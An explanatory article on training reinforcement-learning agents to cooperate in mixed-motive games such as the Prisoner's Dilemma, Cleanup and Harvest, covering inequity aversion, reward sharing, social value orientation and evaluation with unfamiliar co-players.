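# Training agents in mixed-motive environments so that they cooperate with newcomers

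## Social dilemmas, learning agents and what it means to cooperate with a newcomer

A mixed-motive game is one in which the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. For example, fishing crews that share a lake all want fish next year, but each wants a bigger catch today. Researchers in multi-agent learning place several artificial agents in simplified versions of these games and let them learn by trial and error. The agents often learn to take what they can, or to cooperate in a way that works only with the partners they trained with. An agent's behaviour depends on the games it trains in and the other agents it trains with. Designers choose both, so can they choose them in a way that leads agents to cooperate with newcomers too? A newcomer is a co-player (any other agent in the same game) that the agent never met in training.

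The agents learn by reinforcement learning. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into probabilities for its next action, and training changes that rule. In self-play, an agent trains only with copies of itself or with other agents that learn alongside it.

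The games are Markov games. Each has a set of states and gives every player a partial view of the state and a set of actions. A rule turns the current state and the players' joint action into probabilities for the next state. Each player receives its own reward. A selfish player tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is its own reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards.

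### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

The smallest game with the relevant conflict has two players and two moves. In each cell below, player A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so two players who each choose sensibly get 1 apiece when they could have had 3. Game theorists write the four payoffs as T (temptation, 5), R (reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0), and any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is the standard example of a social dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting,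 yet all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row in early 1950. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, observed that repeating the game without a fixed end changes the analysis. He also described a strategy now known as grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.

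Suppose B plays grim trigger, and let δ be the discount factor, which one can also read as the probability that the game continues for another round. If A always cooperates, A earns 3 in every round, a total of 3/(1 − δ). If A defects now, A earns 5 once, and after that the best available payoff is 1 per round, a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

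With δ = 0.9, the totals are 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting. With δ = 0.3, they are about 4.3 and 5.4, so defecting yields more. The general threshold for δ is (T − R)/(T − P). Maor (2010) states in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* that if the players have different discount factors, each player's must meet the threshold for grim trigger to be an equilibrium.

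A doesn't need to care about B for this argument to hold. A cooperates because B would retaliate against defection. If A's partner instead always cooperates or always defects, whatever A does, A does best by defecting in every round. The textbook chapter *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Patience therefore makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't make cooperation the only sensible outcome.

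Experiments with people support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. For a game whose grim-trigger threshold is one third, their statistical model predicts that by their fifteenth repeated game, about 20% of subjects open by cooperating when the chance of another round is 0.105, about 50% when it is 0.5, and about 81% when it is 0.895. A chance of 0.5 is well above the threshold, yet about half the subjects still open by defecting. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is robust to uncertainty about what the other player will do. An agent faces the same uncertainty when it meets a newcomer.

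### From two moves to many players and long games

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with a single move, but overfishing a lake takes thousands of small actions, none of which is a defection on its own. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They take one policy that counts as cooperative and one that counts as defecting, let them play each other in every combination, and write the average long-run payoffs into a two-by-two table. If T, R, P and S in that table satisfy the inequalities of a social dilemma, the underlying Markov game is a sequential social dilemma.

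In Gathering, a two-player game, agents collect apples and can shoot a beam that temporarily removes the rival. Leibo and colleagues measured how often a policy fires the beam. Cooperation here is a matter of degree, so the analyst has to choose one cut-off below which policies count as cooperative and another above which they count as defecting, which can leave a middle range that is neither.

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so it is usually replaced with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The diagram plots a player's payoff against k, the number of co-players who cooperate. One curve, C(k), shows the payoff for cooperating, and the other, D(k), shows the payoff for defecting. A selfish player prefers to defect wherever D(k) is above C(k).

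Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used the diagram to define a sequential social dilemma for N players. In the notation just given (theirs indexes the players slightly differently), three conditions must hold:

- Everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection: C(N − 1) > D(0).
- A cooperator prefers cooperating company to being the only cooperator among defectors: C(N − 1) > C(0).
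- At least one of two temptations is present. Fear means that D(k) > C(k) when k is small, so that a player surrounded by defectors does better to defect too. Greed means that D(k) > C(k) when k is large, so that a player surrounded by cooperators gains by exploiting them.

The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both temptations to defect, fear and greed. Stag Hunt, in which two hunters catch a stag only if both commit to it and either can hunt alone for a smaller reward, involves only fear. Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, involves only greed. The difference matters when an agent meets newcomers. If fear is the only temptation, an agent that trusts the others has no reason to defect, but cooperation is at risk when it doubts a stranger. Greed gives an agent a reason to defect precisely when the strangers are cooperating.

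Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when defection is also the best choice in the short run. More exactly, whatever the starting state and whatever the other agents do, a defecting policy earns the highest return over the next few steps, and the harm to the group comes later.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Two games of this kind recur throughout the literature. Hughes and colleagues set both on a two-dimensional grid with five players, each of which sees only a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself. A player earns 1 point for each apple it eats.

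Cleanup is a public-goods game, in which individuals make a sacrifice to supply something that everyone shares. Apples grow in a field fed by a separate river, which gradually fills with waste. On each step, new waste appears with probability 0.5 until it covers 40% of the river. Apples appear more slowly as waste builds up, and stop appearing at saturation. Each episode starts with the river just past that point, so no apples appear until an agent clears some of the waste. Cleaning earns no points, and agents have to leave the field, where they could be picking apples, to do it.

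Harvest is a commons game, in which individuals are tempted to use up a resource that all of them depend on. Nobody has to supply anything. An empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
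| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. A player who picks every apple in a patch gains a few points immediately but destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. Cooperation here means leaving apples on the tree, especially the last ones in a patch and those that link one patch to the next.

In both games, a player can also give up 1 point to fire a beam that fines another player 50 points. In other versions of Harvest, the beam removes the target from play for a while instead of fining it.

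Nobody can work out by hand how a perfect cooperator or defector would act on such a grid, so researchers build Schelling diagrams from trained agents. To produce the two kinds of behaviour, Hughes and colleagues barred some agents in Harvest from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. Both games qualified as social dilemmas. For *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of nine such games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) took their cooperators from training runs in which all agents shared one reward and their defectors from runs in which each agent had its own. They found greed in Cleanup. In their version, at least three agents must clean before apples grow, and once enough others are cleaning, a free-rider does better than a cleaner. They found fear in the open-field version of Harvest. One defector is enough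 to hurt everyone badly, because it eats the last apple in each patch, but an agent whose co-players all show restraint does best by showing restraint too.

*SocialJax* and an earlier paper reach different conclusions about Harvest. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies a stricter definition, under which total welfare must rise with every additional cooperator and a player must gain by defecting however many co-players defect. Harvest meets that definition too, so greed is present as well as fear. Both findings can be correct, because a Schelling diagram describes particular trained policies in a game, and a different pair of policies can give different curves. A claim such as "mutual restraint is stable in Harvest" should therefore specify the policies it applies to.

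### Why selfish learners tend to defect

Hughes and colleagues trained five selfish agents in each game with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the agents failed to reach a good collective outcome in either. *SocialJax* reports a similar failure in more recent experiments with PPO, another common algorithm. Agents trained on individual rewards reached a return of 0 in Cleanup and 67 in open Harvest, while agents trained on a single shared reward reached 970 and 420.

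Part of the explanation is that an agent's own reward doesn't include the harm its behaviour does to the others. If five equally quick agents can reach an apple, the one that eats it gets the whole point. An agent that leaves it to speed up regrowth can expect only about a fifth of the extra apples.

Hughes and colleagues add two difficulties that concern learning. The first is collective action, where a good outcome requires several agents to change their behaviour together. In the *SocialJax* version of Cleanup, an agent that happens to try cleaning alone sees no apples as a result, because two more cleaners are needed, so its learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The second is temporal credit assignment, the problem of linking a result to the action that caused it. An agent that harvests greedily gets its reward on the same step, but the bare patch it leaves reduces its reward only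 hundreds of steps later, after many other events.

Retaliation, which made cooperation worthwhile in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is also harder to establish among agents that learn from scratch. Grim trigger works because it is already in place when A decides what to do. Early in training, however, all the agents act more or less at random and punish nobody in particular, so defecting carries no special penalty. Moreover, each of the independent learners that Leibo and colleagues studied treats the other as part of a slowly changing environment, without reasoning about how the other learns. Such an agent can learn to respect a co-player who already retaliates, but it cannot decide to cooperate now in order to teach its co-player to cooperate later. The fining beam has the same problem, because the sender loses a point at once and any benefit depends on what the target learns from the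 fine.

Selfish learners sometimes recover after overharvesting. *Gossip Agents* (2026) recounts earlier work that found three stages of learning in the time-out version of Harvest. Agents explore, then overharvest until returns collapse, and finally learn to knock each other out of the game often enough that the few who remain can live off the regrowing apples. Collective return and the orchard both recover in the last stage, but because the agents exclude rivals. A healthy orchard is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless one also looks at how the agents keep it healthy.

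### Three claims about cooperation

"These agents learned to cooperate" can mean at least three things: that they cooperate with the partners they trained with, that they cooperate with newcomers, or that they cooperate even when doing so does not benefit them. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another.

Two grim-trigger players, for example, will cooperate with each other indefinitely. If one of them is paired with a newcomer that is willing to cooperate but defects once by accident, their cooperation ends for good. In richer games, training partners can depend on each other in many more ways, such as by settling who cleans and who picks. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out that co-players are part of an agent's environment, and that a policy that works well against a fixed set of them may become useless when they change. Their paper, *Scalable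 Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, presents the field's main test with unfamiliar co-players.

Success with newcomers does not show why an agent cooperates. An agent that practises reciprocity, cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not, may get on well with a wide range of strangers purely because this increases its own return. Such instrumental cooperation lasts only as long as it serves that return. One test is to announce that the current round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the last. Retaliation is no longer possible and defecting against a cooperator scores 2 points more than cooperating, so an agent that was cooperating for the return will defect. An agent with a cooperative disposition, a tendency to cooperate that persists when cooperating no longer increases its return, will still cooperate.

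An experiment with language models shows how the three can differ, although these models did not learn the games by reinforcement learning on the grid. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules that the players must discover, such as which pair of tools removes which kind of waste. Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps each on the same map. They cannot talk to one another, but each keeps notes from one trial to the next. In one condition, all five agents are copies of the same model, which is the nearest equivalent to familiar partners. In another, five different models play together.

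When each model played with copies of itself, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the eight in both games. In Cleanup, its teams shared the cleaning more widely than any other model's. In Harvest, they kept the orchard productive for much longer, though they too exhausted it before the end of every trial. When the mixed group played Cleanup, Claude kept cleaning and took on a growing share of the work while two of the other models almost stopped. "D never cleans. My best role is clearing G0," it wrote in its notes. The river stayed usable, and the models that cleaned least gained most. When the mixed group played Harvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow once it saw the others take them. "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast," it wrote, and the group exhausted the orchard as early as teams of the weaker models did.

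The Harvest result fits instrumental cooperation, since restraint ended when it was no longer beneficial. The Cleanup result looks like the opposite, and Guo and colleagues describe it as cooperation that lowers the agent's own return. But they measure that loss against what Claude earned in a team of its own copies. Testing for a cooperative disposition would require comparing what Claude earned by cleaning in the mixed group with what it would have earned there had it stopped. If nobody else was going to keep the river clean enough, a purely selfish agent might have cleaned as well, much as a driver in Chicken swerves when the other plainly won't. With only three sampled maps per game, the experiment illustrates these distinctions better than it measures any model's character.

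### Capability and disposition

All three claims concern what agents do, which depends on both their capabilities and their propensities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* distinguishes capabilities, the things an agent is able to do, from propensities, its tendency to do one thing rather than another. To cooperate in Harvest, an agent needs the capability to notice that a patch is close to exhaustion and the propensity to leave it alone. The foundation lists altruism as a propensity, meaning how likely an agent is to choose actions that benefit others but leave it materially worse off.

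Confusing the two leads to errors in both directions. An agent may fail to exploit its co-players only because it is not good enough at pursuing its goals. For example, an agent that harvests too slowly to strip a patch would look restrained. The foundation warns that cooperation arising from such strategic incompetence could give false reassurance, since it may disappear as agents become more capable.

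An agent may also fail to cooperate even when cooperation would serve its selfish interest. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes a mushroom-gathering game in which agents trained with PPO ended up eating almost nothing but the mushrooms that reward only the eater. They earned little, although each would have gained by switching to a cooperative policy. They learned the better policy only when the experimenters introduced the players a few at a time. The obstacle was learning, and overcoming it did not require making the agents less selfish. *OpenSocialJax* contains a smaller example of slow learning. Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest model tested, was the only one whose copies spread the cleaning more widely as the trials went on, and Guo and colleagues attribute this to its slow mastery of the cleaning tools rather than to growing cooperation.

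The foundation distinguishes an agent that follows a norm to avoid the consequences of breaking it from one whose compliance does not depend on those consequences. Even if both agents are fully capable, they behave alike as long as breaking the norm has consequences. To tell them apart, a tester has to find or build a situation in which the agent can defect without consequences and is competent enough to notice that it can.

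## The case for prosocial rewards: inequity aversion and reward sharing

A selfish learner overharvests partly because its reward doesn't include the harm its harvest does to the other players. The most direct remedy is a prosocial reward, which is a training reward that depends on the other players' payoffs as well as the agent's own. This changes only the reward, not the rules of the game or the learning algorithm.

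With prosocial rewards, designers don't have to specify which actions count as cooperative, and agents don't need a model of how their co-players think. Hughes and colleagues argue that their version therefore scales to complex games and large groups more easily than methods that train separate cooperating and defecting policies or model the other agents' behaviour.

### Inequity aversion

The idea of inequity aversion comes from economics. In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people care about their own payoff but also dislike inequality, whether they have more than others or less. This explains behaviour that pure self-interest does not. In the dictator game, for example, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger, and most people give between 10% and 50%.

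In a group of N players, Fehr and Schmidt give player i the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is the player's own payoff and each sum runs over all the other players j. The weight α sets the penalty for earning less than others (disadvantageous inequity), and β sets the penalty for earning more than others (advantageous inequity). Hughes and colleagues nickname these penalties envy and guilt. The nicknames are convenient, but both penalties are just numbers subtracted from a reward.

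Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one player in a group of five earns 10 and the other four earn 2 each. The leader is 8 points ahead of everyone else, so its utility is 10 − 0.05 × 8 = 9.6. Each of the others is 8 points behind the leader and level with the other three, so its average shortfall is 2 and its utility is 2 − 5 × 2 = −8.

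At these weights, a point of average shortfall lowers utility 100 times as much as a point of average lead. The leader therefore has almost no reason to share. If it gave one point to each of the others, its payoff would be 6 and theirs would be 3, and its utility would drop from 9.6 to 5.85. But a trailing player has a strong reason to attack. If it gives up 1 point to fine the leader 50, as the beam in Cleanup and Harvest allows, its own utility rises from −8 to about −3.3, although the group's total payoff falls from 18 to −33. Fehr and Schmidt expected α to exceed β in most people too, though Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence for that as mixed.

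### Comparing players over time

The formula assumes that everyone receives a payoff at the same moment. In Harvest, one agent may eat an apple at step 10 and another at step 12, and a step-by-step comparison would show each of them briefly ahead. Hughes and colleagues therefore keep a trace for each player, a running total in which older rewards fade:

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t).

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that controls how fast rewards fade. The agent's training reward at step t is then

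uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

Every agent can see every player's trace at every step, so its behaviour as well as its reward can depend on who is ahead.

The traces also make guilt weigh more than a β of 0.05 suggests, because an apple stays in the trace for many steps and widens the gap on each of them. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used traces that shrink by a factor of 0.975 per step, so one apple adds 1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + … = 40 to the agent's trace, summed over time. If the agent stays ahead of everyone throughout, the total guilt penalty for that apple is 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, twice what the apple is worth. Discounting later penalties at 0.99 per step lowers the total to about 1.4, which still exceeds the apple's worth and can change the agent's behaviour over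 a long game.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five A3C agents with either guilt or envy, and compared them with selfish A3C agents.

| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | Large improvement, but most of the group must have it | No improvement |
| **Harvest** | Small improvement when all five have it | Large improvement even when one of five has it, at a heavy cost in fines |

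In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because a cleaner river grows apples for the others to eat. Agents learn this quickly by trial and error. In the successful groups, two of the five agents consistently did large amounts of cleaning. Envy doesn't encourage cleaning in this way, because fining a free-rider narrows the gap without making cleaning itself more attractive.

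In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked. Guilt is a noisy signal of when to do this, because who is ahead depends on where apples happen to be. Envy works better because an envious agent fines others when they pull ahead, which is usually when they are overharvesting. The fine comes when and where the overharvesting happens, so the target learns to hold back. A single envious agent can police a whole group this way, but the policing is wasteful, so the group's net return rises by much less than the number of apples it eats.

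Guilt discourages defection only when enough other agents cooperate. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator earns c, a defector earns a larger amount d, and x of the N agents cooperate. A defector then earns (d − c)x/N more than the group average, and its guilt is proportional to that lead. When cooperators are rare, the lead is small, so the defector has almost no guilt to avoid. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guilt can resolve a dilemma when early learning happens to produce several cooperators, as it does in Cleanup but not in Harvest. They also acknowledge that guilty agents are "quite exploitable".

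Two-player games with buttons tested the penalties on their own. Guilt-averse agents gave away apples from their own store, even though this could only reduce their payoff from the game. Envy-averse agents pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, although they gained none themselves. The same formula can therefore produce generosity or spite, depending on whether the guilt weight or the envy weight is large.

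### Faster feedback

Inequity aversion could work by changing how much each action is worth or how soon the agent gets feedback on it. To test this, Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest. The benefit disappeared in both cases.

This supports their view that inequity aversion speeds up credit assignment. An agent that strips a patch in Harvest pulls ahead within a few steps, so a penalty on its lead is an early signal of the damage to come. The test shows that the timing is necessary, but not that it is the whole explanation, since the penalties also change which outcomes the agents prefer.

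### Sharing the whole reward

A simpler design gives every agent the average of everyone's rewards. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma table, both players would then get 3 for mutual cooperation, 2.5 if one defects and 1 if both do. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so the conflict of interest disappears. The shared-reward runs in *SocialJax* show how much this can achieve.

Agents that share a reward still face a difficult learning problem. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe two problems with a single joint reward when agents see only part of the game. The first is that an agent receives spurious rewards for events it had nothing to do with. The second is the "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, its partner learns to do little, because it receives the reward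 anyway and its own experiments mostly hinder the first agent. Sunehag and colleagues train a network that splits the team's expected return into a part for each agent, which gives each one a clearer signal about its own contribution.

Hughes and colleagues add that the problem of spurious rewards gets worse as the group grows, and that agents trained on a group reward overfit to their co-players' results. They also object that a joint reward assumes away their question of how cooperation can arise among individuals with separate interests.

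An average also doesn't show which agents do the work. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup, where each attempt to clean has a 50% chance of failing. They ran each method ten times and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode.

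| Training reward | Both clean | One cleans | Neither cleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Altruism combined with fairness | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Under a shared average, one agent cleaned and the other ate in every run. The average is the same whether the apples split 10–0 or 5–5, so nothing pushes the pair towards an even split. The utility that Wei and colleagues propose does distinguish these cases. For two players it is

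u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where α is now the weight on the agent's own return. With ρ = 1, this is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality more heavily. Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup. With returns of 5 each, an agent's utility is 5. If the agent takes 10 and leaves its partner nothing, its utility is only about 0.02, and if the partner takes everything, it is about 1.7. Neither role in a cleaner-and-eater arrangement is attractive.

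The pairs trained this way earned rewards worth 0.31 apples per step, compared with 0.18 under the shared average and 0.14 under inequity aversion. When Wei and colleagues varied the settings separately, more altruism produced more cleaning, while more concern for fairness spread the cleaning more evenly without increasing the amount. Almost complete selflessness was counterproductive because it made both the returns and the work very unequal. The combined utility had a smaller advantage in the normal version of Cleanup, where both agents cleaned in six of ten runs, compared with three under inequity aversion.

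However, a division of labour can be efficient. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) compared many kinds of prosocial reward among five agents in Cleanup. The most productive kind rewarded each agent for the others' average success as well as its own, and the group ate 1,530 apples. But the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Whether that is a success depends on whether the designer cares only about the total number of apples eaten.

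### Sharing part of the reward

In most designs, agents share only part of their rewards. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a particularly common design, usually called altruism, in which an agent receives a proportion of its own reward and a proportion of the group's mean reward. This raises the question of how much sharing a game requires.

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), each player keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other players. The paper defines the symmetrical self-interest level, s*, as the largest share that players can keep while everyone still prefers to cooperate. For n players, s* lies between 1/n and 1. At s = 1/n, every player receives the average reward, and at s = 1, nobody shares anything.

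In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier table, if the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting. If the other player defects, the player gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating, because the defector passes on part of its 5, and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good in both cases when s ≤ 0.6, so each player can keep up to 60% of its own reward.

Larger groups may need more sharing. In one public-goods game, each unit that a player contributes becomes k units, which all n players divide equally. If players keep a share s of their rewards and exchange the rest, a player that contributes a unit loses s and gains k/n, so it contributes if s is below k/n. With k = 2, players can keep up to 40% of their rewards in a group of five, but only 4% in a group of fifty. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* derives thresholds of this form for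 a public-goods game in which contributions become less productive beyond a certain point. In that game, players that share moderately contribute up to that point, and they contribute fully only if they share more. These thresholds describe what perfect learners would prefer, but they don't guarantee that real learners will find the cooperative policy.

### When one prosocial agent is enough

So far, all agents in a group have had the same kind of reward, except for the one envious agent in Harvest. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) ask what a designer can achieve by changing the reward of just one agent among selfish learners. Their prosocial agent maximises (1 − w) times its own reward plus w times its partner's, so w = 0 is purely selfish and w = 0.5 weights both equally.

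In a Stag Hunt, the only reason for a selfish player not to cooperate is fear that its partner won't. Suppose that joint hunting pays each player 2, foraging pays 1 whatever the other does, and hunting alone pays −2. A selfish player that expects its partner to hunt with probability p gets 2p − 2(1 − p) on average from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is at least 0.75. A player that weights its partner's reward equally with its own (w = 0.5) also counts the harm to a partner left to hunt alone, so it hunts if p is at least 0.375. As it hunts more often, its partner comes to expect it to hunt and may start hunting as well.

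Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in two-player Stag Hunts, making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting together. Beyond a certain level of prosociality, joint hunting becomes the only stable result of learning. In simulations of the simple two-player game, one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two. The prosocial agent also earns more in the long run, so even a designer who cares only about that agent's payoff has a reason to make it prosocial.

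The effect depends on the structure of the game. Among five agents, one prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could lead the whole group to cooperate, but one agent in a fully connected network had little influence. In a game where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's benefit, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. On a small grid where a stag chases the nearest agent, a lone prosocial agent helped little, because it was usually gored alone during early random movement and learned to avoid the stag.

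This is the best result for an agent that must work with others its designer doesn't control. But the partners in these experiments keep learning alongside the agent, and they have nothing to gain by exploiting a hunter. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that in a social dilemma, a partner may exploit a prosocial agent, and that an agent does better by being selfish if its partner won't adapt. Prosocial rewards can also slow learning when an agent has little effect on the others, because variation in their rewards adds noise to its own.

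### Mixed populations

Another way to set an agent's concern for others is to give it a target for how rewards should divide. Psychologists call a person's preference of this kind Social Value Orientation, or SVO. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle,

θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward).

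If an agent earns as much as the others on average, the angle θ is 45°. If it earns nothing while they earn something, θ is 90°. Its training reward is its own reward minus w × |θ_SVO − θ|, where θ_SVO is its target angle and w weights the penalty for missing it. A target of 0° describes an individualist, 45° a prosocial agent and 90° a pure altruist.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in two games, Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches. Each episode used five agents drawn from the population. All agents in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in a mixed population varied around an average. The table gives average group returns, with an equality score in brackets that is 1 when everyone earns the same.

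| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Groups made up entirely of altruistic agents earned a high total reward but divided it unequally. If every agent aims to leave all the apples to the others, no apples get eaten. Most agents worked for the group, while a few specialised in eating, even though this went against their own targets. McKee and colleagues regard this as a variant of the lazy-agent problem.

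Mixed populations had higher median returns than uniform ones, 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues credit diversity, which gives agents different reasons to take up different roles. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the success of the mixed 75° groups could come from strong but incomplete altruism rather than from diversity. They did test both kinds of population at an average of 45°, and the group returns were similar. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but had no clear effect of this kind in Cleanup.

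### Choosing the weights

Hughes and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and McKee and colleagues all searched for settings that worked in their games, and the best settings differed between Cleanup and Harvest. If a designer has to retune an agent's concern for others in each new game, the designer has not produced a general tendency to cooperate.

Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-written formula with a small neural network that turns every player's trace into an extra reward. Reinforcement learning trained the agents within episodes, while a slower evolutionary process copied and altered the best-scoring reward networks. Agents played in groups of five drawn from a population of 50.

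When Wang and colleagues gave each agent its own reward network and selected networks by the agent's own return, the networks evolved to be selfish. In randomly drawn groups, these agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without reward networks, and only moderately better in Harvest. Agents did cooperate when cooperative agents were matched with each other, but this matching requires a reliable measure of who is cooperative. Wang and colleagues also achieved cooperation by giving all five players in an episode the same reward network and selecting networks by the group's total return. Even in randomly drawn groups, these agents performed as well as agents with hand-set inequity aversion.

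The evolved networks also differed between games. In Cleanup, it was enough to make other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network was more complicated, with large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues think may have helped prevent overharvesting. Evolving the weights removes the need to guess them, but a network evolved for one game may not suit another.

It also leaves a designer to decide what evolution selects for. The networks became prosocial when Wang and colleagues imposed a shared network and scored it by the group's performance. *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (2018) shows why separate owners might not adopt prosocial rewards voluntarily. In its simulations, more sharing raised the total reward, but agents that didn't share earned more than those that did, so the decision to adopt a prosocial reward can itself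 be a social dilemma.

Fixed formulas work especially poorly when agents start from unequal positions. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) uses a version of Harvest in which two of the four agents start near the apples and two start far away. Inequity aversion performed poorly. Training on the collective reward sustained the orchard better, but the agents that started nearby ended up with more. With the paper's own method, which adjusts each learning step according to whether the agent's interest conflicts with the group's, all four agents achieved similar returns. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) also tests inequity aversion and SVO in asymmetric games, including one where apples are worth different amounts to different agents. It proposes modified versions of these methods that rely on local information.

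### Seeing other players' rewards

All the formulas above use the other players' rewards as inputs. A simulation can supply these, but rival car manufacturers, for example, have no reason to publish their vehicles' reward signals. Hughes and colleagues' agents need this information both in training, where the traces enter their rewards, and when they act, because the traces are part of their observations.

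Mohamed and colleagues remove much of this dependence. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies that prediction to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. These estimates replace the others' true rewards in formulas such as inequity aversion. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

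In Cleanup, a self-referenced version of inequity aversion led each of the five agents to eat about a fifth of the apples and do about a fifth of the cleaning. The group ate about 12% fewer apples than the one that left its poorest agent with nothing, but it did better than agents whose inequity aversion used the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this advantage to timing. Under true rewards, an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner may soon have apples too. With true rewards and a strong guilt penalty, their agents stopped eating altogether. The self-referenced agents corrected the comparison by also estimating each player's future prospects.

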